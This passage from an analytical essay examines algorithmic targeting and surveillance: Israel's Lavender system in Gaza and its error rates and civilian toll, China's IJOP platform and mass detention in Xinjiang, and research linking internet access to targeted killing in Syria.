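The first denial is hard to reconcile with a private lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the military had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

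On the other points, both accounts could be partly true, because the military's reply mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), some Israeli academics side with the military, arguing that these systems' output is preliminary and that people review it later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but it judges from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

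### What a 10% error rate means

The 10% is a share of the people Lavender flagged, so it corresponds to a precision of 90%. If it applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would be wrong. An article from the Lieber Institute at West Point also infers that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. But the sample was small. If staff checked 300 names and 30 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate across the whole list would be about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. These estimates don't measure how many people were bombed by mistake, because the military did not strike everyone on the list.

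Even if 10% of the people Lavender flagged were not fighters, its false positive rate could be very low. In a population of 2.3 million, 3,700 mistakes would mean that it wrongly flagged only about 0.16% of non-fighters. As in the hypothetical province at the start, a system that classifies almost everyone correctly can still falsely accuse thousands of people.

The sample check did not measure how many fighters Lavender missed. If 33,300 of the names were right, they would make up 95% of a force of 35,000, but only 70% of the 47,653 people whom a later Israeli database listed as active fighters. To estimate recall, staff would also have had to investigate people with low scores.

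The 90% accuracy found in the original check may not apply to later versions of the list. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." People just below the old threshold resemble known fighters less, so a larger share of them are likely to be civilians. Suppose a lower threshold added 10,000 names to the 37,000 and only 60% of the new ones were fighters. The number of wrong names would rise from 3,700 to 7,700, and the error rate from 10% to about 16%. Officers who still relied on the original check would underestimate how often the list was wrong.

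### Whether resembling a member makes someone a target

A measurement has construct validity if it measures what its users take it to measure. Lavender measured how closely a person's data resembled that of known members. Under the law the military cites in its reply, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. Resemblance may be evidence of membership, but fighters' relatives, people who shared a fighter's name and people who had acquired a fighter's old phone could also score highly. So could police officers and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of fighters.

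The label "Hamas operative" was also vague. One officer asked whether it covered a man who helped Hamas without a salary, or one who had since left. Hamas was Gaza's government, so many people worked for it without fighting. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the developers used the term loosely, and that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A program trained to treat such people as fighters searches for more people like them.

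Loosening the label can lengthen the list without making it look less accurate. Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people, of whom 800 are fighters, 100 are police officers or rescue workers, and 100 have no link to Hamas. The list's precision is 90% if the staff checking it count anyone employed by Hamas as correct, but 80% if they count only fighters. The reports are unclear about which definition the real check used. Abraham writes at one point that the check measured "affiliation with Hamas" and elsewhere that the remaining 10% were not members of the military wing.

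B. said that the definition of an operative changed during the war, and that when it was broad, the machine listed police and civil defence workers. He objected partly on practical grounds, saying that these people helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers, and that it would be a shame to waste bombs on them.

As with the misidentified civilians in Afghanistan, more accurate weapons would not solve this problem. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, Suchman (2025) distinguishes between how precisely a weapon hits its target and whether that target was a valid choice. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), arguing that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

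### Strikes on homes and accepted civilian deaths

Most of the civilian deaths the officers described came from bombing suspected fighters at home, not from misidentification. The military preferred to strike them there, usually at night, because its surveillance systems could easily link each person to a house. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target had entered his family's home. Officers told Abraham that the air force used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs often destroyed the whole building.

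Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the military accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it targeted, whereas in the past it had accepted none. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. The limit exceeded 100 for a few senior commanders. An American general who helped run the air war against the Islamic State said that the limit in that campaign was typically zero for a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

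A hypothetical example shows how much difference better identification could have made under these rules. Suppose officers bomb 100 houses, each containing one man on the list and ten members of his family, and everyone inside dies. One of Abraham's sources used the same household size as an illustration.

| | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the men are fighters | 90 | 1,010 |
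| Analysts catch all ten mistakes and cancel those strikes | 90 | 900 |
| 90% of the men are fighters, but officers strike only when they are alone | 90 | 10 |

A perfect list would have prevented 11% of the civilian deaths in this example. Waiting until the men were alone would have prevented 99%, although some of the men might have escaped or attacked Israeli soldiers in the meantime. An error rate of 10% is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians will die.

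Other people died because the military did not know where its target was. Officers sometimes bombed a house after the targeted man had left. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a +972 investigation republished by AURDIP, reports that when commanders were hiding in tunnels, the military sometimes knew their position only to within tens or hundreds of metres, and it collapsed several apartment buildings to cover the area.

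Some strikes had little to do with identifying fighters. Of the 2,687 targets Israel bombed in the first five days of the war, the military classed 1,329 as "power targets", which included residential towers, banks and government offices. Officers who had planned such strikes in earlier wars told +972 that the aim was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The military said all its attacks had legitimate military targets.

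The officers disagree about how long the attacks on junior targets lasted. Most of their accounts suggest that these strikes expanded after the sample check, two weeks into the war. Another officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. If he is right, much of the bombing happened before the military approved Lavender for general use, and Lavender may have led to fewer deaths than Abraham's account implies.

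### Whether the software caused the bombing

In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI enabled mass bombing by producing targets at unprecedented speed and by making the campaign look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

According to a summary of the article, Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the military's chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet on the second day of the bombing that Israel had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and wanted the buildings flattened.

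If this account is accurate, the demand for heavy bombing came before the lists, and the software helped meet it. Israel could have bombed Gaza heavily without AI, as other air forces have done in other cities. But a military that wants a named target for every strike can carry out far more strikes if a machine supplies the names. Shereshevsky similarly argues that producing targets faster can be more dangerous than misidentifying them.

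### Who was killed

Airwars counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in Gaza in 25 days of October 2023, nearly four times as many as in any month of any other conflict it has documented. At least 20 civilians died in each of 65 incidents, which together account for at least 1,300 deaths, or a quarter of the total. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, more than half of the people killed in the first month came from 1,340 families. One would expect this from a campaign against homes.

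The best evidence on the share of fighters among the dead comes from Israel's own records. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation with Local Call and *The Guardian*, reports figures from a military intelligence database of 47,653 people considered active in the two armed groups. Sources said the names came from the groups' documents, which Israel had captured. By May 2025, the database listed 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all.

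Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. Subtracting 8,900 fighters leaves 44,100 people, or 83% of the dead. If only the fighters whose deaths were certain are subtracted, the civilian share is 86%.

These percentages could be off in either direction. The database leaves out fighters whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group, so the true number of dead fighters is probably higher. But the ministry's total may miss many thousands of deaths, including people buried under rubble, and most of those could be civilians.

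Most of the dead would be civilians even if these gaps hid thousands more dead fighters. The military's Southern Command had earlier estimated, without a list of names, that 17,000 fighters were dead. With that figure, civilians would still make up 68% of the dead. Netanyahu claimed in 2024 that one civilian had been killed for each fighter. For that ratio to hold in May 2025, Israel would have had to kill about 26,500 fighters, three times as many as the database recorded.

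Sources told the reporters that the higher official estimates relied on commanders who counted dead civilians as fighters. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as "terrorists", though an officer said that all but two were unarmed. The commander of Unit 8200 circulated a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed, and a retired general said that units lied because the military measured success by the number of dead. The American body count in Vietnam had the same weakness.

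In its first reply to the investigation, in July 2025, the military did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it said that they were incorrect and did not reflect its data, but it did not explain why.

The database cannot show how many civilians died because of Lavender. It does not record which strikes used the system, and many people died in ground fighting, strikes on tunnels and attacks on power targets. However, comparing its names with Lavender's could test the system better than the original sample check did, because captured membership lists do not depend on phone behaviour. The military has not published such a comparison.

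### Palestinian opinion and Hamas's recruits

The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research has repeatedly asked Palestinians whether Hamas was right to launch the 7 October attack, given its results so far. The table shows the share who said yes.

| Poll | Gaza | West Bank |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 57% | 82% |
| March 2024 | 71% | 71% |
| June 2024 | 57% | 73% |
| September 2024 | 39% | 64% |
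| May 2025 | 37% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 44% | 59% |

Support for the attack rose in Gaza during the first months of the war, then fell well below its starting point. It partly recovered in October 2025, just after a ceasefire began. Support was usually higher in the West Bank than in Gaza, though people there had suffered much less from the war. This does not fit the simple theory that each civilian death increases support for the insurgents. Many Gazans may have blamed Israel for the bombing and still concluded that the attack had brought disaster on them.

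The polls may be inaccurate, because interviewing people during a war is difficult and Gazans might have been afraid to criticise Hamas. In 2024 the Israeli military published documents that it said showed Hamas had falsified the March results, though the polling centre said it had found no evidence of this. People who approve of the attack also do not necessarily want Hamas to govern, and the question does not measure whether people would give Israel information about fighters.

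Hamas also replaced many of the men it lost. +972 cites American intelligence estimates that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many militants as it had lost.

Whether Hamas grew or shrank depends on which estimate of its losses is right. If Israel had killed 8,900 fighters, the database's estimate in May 2025, 15,000 recruits would more than replace them. If it had killed 20,000, the figure Cohen uses, Hamas would be about 5,000 men short. In either case, new recruits are poor substitutes for experienced commanders, and Cohen describes the organisation as a shadow of the force that invaded Israel.

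It is also unclear why people joined. B. thought bereavement would make it much easier for Hamas to recruit in ten years' time, but some wartime recruits may have wanted a salary, food or protection in a place where most other jobs had disappeared. The estimates do not separate recruits by motive or by how heavily their area was bombed.

### Whether Israel needed the population's support

Israel's security establishment never adopted population-centred counterinsurgency, the approach in the 2006 American manual that relies on winning civilians' support. Some Israeli analysts thought winning over Palestinians was impossible, and the early polls strengthened that view. Officers also remembered that dozens of soldiers had died each year during the occupation of southern Lebanon from 1982 to 2000, and that the occupation had helped create Hezbollah. Before October 2023, by some estimates, up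 to half of Israel's active-duty soldiers were in the West Bank, mostly defending settlements.

Israel therefore preferred short wars that weakened Hamas for a few years, a strategy its thinkers called "mowing the grass." After 7 October it set out to destroy Hamas, but it still planned to clear each area and withdraw. Cohen argues that this plan failed for reasons the older theory predicts. Hamas returned to areas that Israeli forces had left, and places such as Jabalia and Khan Yunis each required three large operations. The balance began to shift only in the last months, when Israeli forces stayed in the areas they had captured.

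Israel also had no credible plan for who would govern Gaza in place of Hamas. It eventually armed local clans, but Hamas began rooting them out as soon as the ceasefire took hold. Kalyvas's theory would predict this, since people who cooperate with an army become vulnerable when it cannot protect them. According to Cohen, in February 2026 Hamas still dominated the half of Gaza that Israel did not occupy.

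Cohen calls this only a partial rehabilitation. He thinks Israel won decisively by military measures, killing most of Hamas's top commanders and destroying about 90% of its rockets. He also doubts that winning "hearts and minds" produced American successes in Iraq. In his view, treating civilians better matters partly because of opinion abroad. Israel depends on American weapons and diplomatic support, and the share of Americans with a negative view of the country rose by 11 percentage points between March 2022 and March 2025.

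This evidence supports holding territory and replacing the insurgents' government more than persuasion. Hazelton could accept most of it, since her theory also relies on controlling civilians and working with local elites. Killing thousands of fighters did not remove Hamas from power, whether or not the list was accurate. But Israel never seriously tried the population-centred approach in Gaza, so the war cannot show that it would have worked better.

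### The surveillance failure of 7 October 2023

Before the war, Gaza was among the most closely watched places in the world. Balloons and a squadron of drones covered the entire territory at all times, according to Israeli military statements cited in *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare* (Lahmann, 2025). Israel also collected phone location data and monitored what Palestinians wrote online. A barrier costing about a billion dollars, with remote cameras and guard posts, separated Gaza from Israel. Despite this surveillance, the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 surprised the Israeli military.

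Only a small group of Hamas leaders knew the date of the operation, and many of the fighters learned of it shortly before it began. Surveillance of ordinary members therefore could not have revealed the date. Hamas had also stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, which made it look cautious.

But Cohen notes that Israel had intercepted Hamas's battle plan a year in advance. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that the document was about 40 pages long and described rockets, drones to disable border cameras, and gunmen crossing by motorcycle, by paraglider and on foot. Officials thought an attack of that size was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed her concerns.

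Those officials had reasons for their view. Israel was letting Qatar send money to Gaza and some 18,000 Gazans work in Israel, and it believed Hamas would not want to lose these benefits. The military's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that officers had long assumed Hamas was deterred and that they would be warned if this changed. The assumption also affected what intelligence Israel collected. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort.

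The last warnings were more ambiguous. On the night before the attack, Hamas fighters activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. The military later said the fighters had done this before without attacking. Acting on every such signal would have meant many false alarms, and the real warning looks more obvious in hindsight than it did at the time.

Israel therefore did not know the date of the attack largely because of concealment, but its analysts' assumptions better explain why it left the border so poorly defended. Knowing the date would have made the attack much easier to stop, but the plan and the exercises already justified stronger defences.

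Machine learning might have flagged the match between the July exercise and the plan, but an analyst had already noticed it. Training data from earlier years would have included many exercises and SIM card activations that were not followed by an attack, and no invasion on this scale. A program trained on that data could easily have reproduced the officers' assumption and given the events of that night a low score.

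## Xinjiang and Assad's Syria: governments monitoring their own populations

Israel watched Gaza mostly from outside. A government can collect far more data on people it rules, because it can make them register their phones, stop them at checkpoints and send officials into their homes. China has done all of this in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. During the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, Bashar al-Assad's government could restrict its opponents' access to the internet or leave them online and monitor them.

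### Whether Xinjiang had an insurgency

The Chinese government says it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism in Xinjiang. It cites attacks such as the 2014 market bombing in Urumqi, the regional capital, and blames some of them on foreign groups. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) mentions some facts that support this account. The Turkistan Islamic Party, a militant group, claimed responsibility for attacks in Beijing and Urumqi, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

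Critics accept that there were attacks but doubt that an organised armed movement was behind them. Some attacks may have grown out of local or personal grievances, and outsiders can't easily check because the government controls information about them. Chinese law also defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that the authorities can punish people for "abnormal" beards. Elsewhere in China, officials tend to treat similar violence as ordinary crime, as they did with the mail bombs that killed seven people in Guangxi in 2015.

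The public evidence for scattered attacks in Xinjiang is clearer than the evidence for an insurgency. Beijing calls its policy "preventive counterterrorism." According to the New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China's 'Preventive Counterterrorism' in Xinjiang*, Beijing claims to detect early signs of radicalisation and educate people before they commit attacks. In practice, it has detained more than a million people without trial since 2016.

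### What the platform collects

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that combines data on Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. A state-owned military contractor built it after announcing plans in 2016 to use records of everyday behaviour to predict terrorism.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. They could read the app's code and recreate many of its screens, but did not log in or connect to its servers. Their analysis is therefore good evidence of the instructions officials received through the app, but weaker evidence of how the central system chose people.

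Some of the data come from cameras in public places, including some with facial recognition, and from devices that identify nearby phones and computers over wifi. The platform also receives data from checkpoints and from the gates of schools and housing compounds, and it tracks electricity use, visits to petrol stations, and the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles. In a separate programme, the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

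But the platform also needs a lot of human labour. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, and some regularly stay in Muslim families' homes. Officials enter details into the platform as small as the colour of a car and a person's height to the centimetre. Kalyvas distinguished information people volunteer from information an army extracts by coercion, and answers to an official who can send someone to a camp are much closer to the second kind.

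The app lists 36 types of people for special attention and 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype. Some types have an obvious connection to security, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up. Most are defined by behaviour that could easily have an innocent explanation.

| What the app treats as suspicious | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|
| A household uses an abnormal amount of electricity | Someone has bought a heater |
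| A person stops using a smartphone | The phone broke and a new one costs too much |
| A driver is not the car's registered owner | A relative lent the car |
| A person seldom uses the front door or talks to neighbours | The back door is nearer, or the neighbours have quarrelled |
| A person has returned from abroad | A course or a business trip ended |

Together, many such rules can flag a large number of innocent people even if each rule flags few. If each of the 36 types covered 1% of innocent people, and the errors were independent, about 30% of innocent people would fit at least one type. The real errors would overlap, which would lower that figure, but some of the rules probably cover far more than 1% of people. The system also flags people for their relationships, so one person's new phone number can prompt an investigation of the whole family.

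Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seems to consist of simple if-then rules. If someone drives a car registered to another person, for example, the app prompts an official to investigate. Facial recognition relies on machine learning, but outsiders don't know whether the central system does too. Like the Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam, it may mostly apply rules that people wrote. Xinjiang is therefore better evidence about collecting data on almost everyone than about machine learning.

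### How a flag leads to detention

When the platform flags someone, it sends an "investigative mission" to a local official's phone. The official visits the person or their relatives, asks a set list of questions, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. A made-up example in the app's code describes a man who has repeatedly appeared in "inappropriate locations" and shows strong religiousness.

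Leaked bulletins from June 2017 show how the regional Communist Party command used the results. They belong to the China Cables, classified documents that journalists published in 2019 and that the Chinese embassy in London called a fabrication. Some of the bulletins list people who share a trait. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times in under two years. The NSA's SKYNET experiment looked for a similar pattern, treating frequent SIM card changes as suspicious. The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and then applied for Chinese visas.

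The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang during the week of 19 to 25 June.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
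| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |

The bulletin does not account for the other 2%, and some of its local figures do not add up. None of its categories is for suspects whom officials had cleared. Only 706 of the 16,389 people detained that week (about 4%) were criminal suspects, and criminal detention in China comes before any formal arrest or trial.

A flagged person's chance of being sent to a camp also seems to have depended heavily on where they lived. Officials in Hotan sent about 75% of flagged people to camps and detained another 17% as criminal suspects, while officials in Kizilsu sent 28% to camps. The bulletin lists no criminal detentions in Kashgar, where the platform flagged 16,354 people. Differences this large suggest that local officials' decisions mattered as much as the data, though the platform may have flagged different kinds of people in each prefecture.

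Even a government with this much power struggled to keep its data accurate. The Party Committee Command complained that officials could not verify many of the people flagged. Some had moved away, some used phones or identity documents registered to someone else, and some had died but their papers were still being used by another person. Instead of treating these problems as a reason for doubt, the command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them.

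*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) orders officials in Xinjiang to prosecute people who are suspected of terrorism after an investigation, and to put those they cannot yet clear of suspicion into "concentrated training." These investigations do little to correct the IJOP platform's false positives, because an official can seldom prove that someone has no connection to terrorism. An innocent person could therefore go to a camp because the investigation had found nothing either way.

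### The people on the Aksu list

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom the platform had apparently flagged and officials had then detained. The spreadsheet comes from one part of Aksu prefecture and covers detentions from mid-2016 to late 2018. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and two experts on Xinjiang judged it authentic.

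The authorities gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for detaining about 10% of the people listed, but did not accuse any of this group of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About one in five of them, or about 2% of the whole list, had allegedly downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone accused of doing so, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism.

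The reasons listed in the other entries include studying the Quran without permission, having too many children, travelling to another city, and repeatedly switching off a phone. Officials detained some people for being "generally untrustworthy" and others for being young, which meant born in the 1980s or later. One man's offences were studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. A woman Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, which her sister answered when the organization's researchers called it.

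Most entries are only a sentence or two, so the police may have had more evidence about some people than the list includes. But if officials had known of a planned attack, they would have had little reason to write down a phone call instead. The list also contains only detainees, so it doesn't show how many people the platform flagged but officials let go.

An official who helped to run the system told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that so many of the reasons were trivial because each area had been given an arrest quota. At first, the official said, they arrested people who spread terrorist videos, sent money to a banned group or joined riots. After the quotas came in, "we began to arrest people randomly," including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, whom they accused of extremism.

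The same official and his colleagues later stopped taking the checks seriously because there were too many. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. A villager with something to hide would presumably have said yes too. The records therefore include innocent people whom officials labelled extremists to fill a quota, and people whom they cleared without checking. A program trained on these records would learn from both kinds of error.

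### Stopping attacks by detaining mostly innocent people

A government can stop attacks without identifying the attackers if it detains enough people. Suppose that 13,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims would take part in an attack if they could. The government says it arrested that many terrorists over five years, but 13,000 is probably far too high an estimate of potential attackers. If officials detained a million people at random, they would catch about 1,000 of the 13,000. If the platform made would-be attackers ten times as likely as the average person to be detained, officials would catch about 10,000, and attacks might well become rare. But 990,000 of the detainees, or 99%, would be innocent.

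In this example, recall is 77% and precision is 1%. A fall in attacks reflects recall, so officials who judged the platform by the number of attacks would consider it a success and never notice its low precision. An army that killed the people on its lists would anger their families and perhaps create more recruits for the enemy, but the government in Xinjiang was strong enough to detain the families as well.

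Its aims also help to explain why it accepted so many false positives. In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici ask why China moved to mass detention and re-education in 2017. Common explanations include ethnic unrest, a harder policy towards minorities, and the arrival of a new regional leader, Chen Quanguo, who had built a dense police network in Tibet. The three political scientists think these leave out a change in how the Party saw threats from abroad. Between 2014 and 2016, Uyghur contacts with militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East went from a theoretical risk to a real one. Chinese leaders also came to believe that Muslims in China were more vulnerable to such groups than previously thought, and set out to "inoculate" the population.

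This would explain why the platform tracks foreign phone calls, travel and relatives abroad so closely. It would also mean that the government was not mainly trying to find terrorists. If the aim is to inoculate people, someone who has done nothing is still a suitable candidate, just as a doctor vaccinates healthy people, so choosing Ms. T may not have been a mistake by the government's own standard. The theory explains how Chinese leaders perceived the threat, but the threat may have been smaller than they believed, and the theory does not justify their response. Human Rights Watch goes further and concludes that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the platform.

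### Whether surveillance ended the attacks

Chinese officials say Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016, and they credit their security measures. Outsiders cannot verify this because the same government controls the news. But a large attack would be hard to hide completely, and Greitens and her colleagues give no reason to expect the violence would have stopped by itself. It is plausible that the measures as a whole prevented attacks.

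The platform's contribution is hard to measure because the government did many other things at the same time. It detained more than a million people, put police stations on street corners, divided towns into small areas for closer monitoring, and stopped many people from leaving their home districts or the country. Any of these could have reduced attacks without the platform. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to compare places that had the platform with places that had just as many police and detainees but chose whom to detain in some other way. The quotas make the platform's contribution look smaller, since officials who had to fill them would have detained a similar number of people whatever it recommended.

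Among the earlier cases, Xinjiang most resembles Malaya. In Hazelton's account, Britain confined about half a million civilians there and did not need to know which of them supported the insurgents. Xinjiang also fits Kalyvas's exception for governments so strong that their opponents can protect nobody. Obeying gave residents little protection, because they could not undo a trip they had taken years earlier or choose their relatives. In a contested war zone, that would have given them a reason to join the rebels, but there were none to join in Xinjiang.

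Mir argued that surveillance in Waziristan worked without the population's support, and Xinjiang may be a more extreme example. But nobody can measure support there, because a survey would endanger the people who answered it, and silence in a place with so many informants and cameras does not indicate consent. Some officials were unhappy too, and the one who described the quotas said that everyone wanted to leave the job.

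Documents from 2018 to 2020 show officials using the platform for purposes that had little to do with terrorism. According to Human Rights Watch, they used its data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief and to choose model Party members. In Turpan they used it to select politically reliable people for a programme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. The platform also exchanged data with a registry of second-hand cars. In January 2020 the company that built the platform had a contract worth nearly $43 million for a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. It is unclear how the police there use it.

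Once a government has built such a system, each new use costs little, so the government no longer needs the original threat to justify the expense. Cheap reuse also spreads errors. Someone wrongly flagged in 2017 might later lose a job or a welfare payment because another agency received the same record.

### Internet access and targeted killing in Syria

Assad's government faced an armed rebellion that held large parts of the country, and it could not send officials to every home. In *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020), the political scientist Anita Gohdes argues that the government had to choose between two advantages of controlling the internet. Cutting people off would make it harder for the opposition to organise, while leaving them online would let the security services see what they wrote and whom they contacted, and use this to find particular people. A government that cuts the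 connection loses that information, so Gohdes expected it to kill less selectively.

She expected surveillance to matter most in areas the government did not fully control. This fits Kalyvas's theory. Where a government is firmly in charge, it already has police and informers, and online messages may add little to what they report. In a contested town, residents are afraid to inform, but they still send messages to one another.

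To test this, Gohdes compared internet access and killings across Syria's governorates, or provinces, over time. She measured access with repeated surveys of whether broadband and mobile internet worked in different parts of the country. For killings, she used individual records collected by groups that documented the war, many of which include a short description of the death. She labelled a sample by hand as targeted or untargeted and trained a program to classify the rest from their wording. A record of a man whom soldiers arrested and then executed would count as targeted, for example, and one of a family killed by shelling as untargeted.

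Gohdes (2014) presented early results at a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. About one in four killings was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access. The published article also found that killings were more targeted where access was greater.

However, a higher targeted share in the 2014 data could reflect either better information or less shelling. Suppose government forces in one province kill 40 people they have singled out and 120 others by shelling, while in another province the figures are 40 and 360. The targeted share is 25% in the first province and 10% in the second, though the forces singled out the same number of people in both.

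Fighting can also destroy phone lines and power stations, so a province under heavy bombardment would have little internet access and many untargeted deaths even if the security services learned nothing online. Or the government might cut the connection just before an offensive to stop rebels from coordinating. Comparing the same province over time removes permanent differences between provinces, but not these problems, because the fighting also changes over time.

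Missing records could also distort the result. Without the internet, activists may struggle to report deaths, and executions in cells are easier to miss than air strikes on streets. Untargeted killings would therefore be overrepresented in records from places without access. Gohdes dealt with this "dark figure" of unrecorded deaths as a separate step in her 2014 analysis. The usual method is to compare lists that different groups compiled. If one group recorded 100 deaths, another recorded 80, and 40 names appear on both lists, the second group found 40% of the first group's cases. If it also found 40% of all deaths, there were about 200 deaths, and 60 of them appear on neither list. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to hear about the same deaths.

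Gohdes's study is good evidence that access to people's communications went together with more selective killing. It is only indirect evidence that surveillance was the reason, because she observed internet access and killings but not the surveillance itself. Her results also don't show that the Syrian government used machine learning. She used it to read the records, but the security services could have found people by reading messages or taking over an activist's account.

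Killing can become more selective without becoming more lawful or less repressive. A killing counts as targeted if government forces chose the victim, whatever the reason. The victim might be a rebel commander, or someone who organised a protest, filmed a massacre or treated the wounded. Killing any of the last three would be murder, however accurately the security services had identified the person, and so would executing a captured rebel. A government that regards peaceful critics as enemies can have excellent information about them and still kill mostly civilians.

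Surveillance did not replace indiscriminate violence either. The Syrian government could single out some opponents and still shell the neighbourhoods where they lived. In Gohdes's early figures, about three in four killings were untargeted even where the internet was fully accessible.
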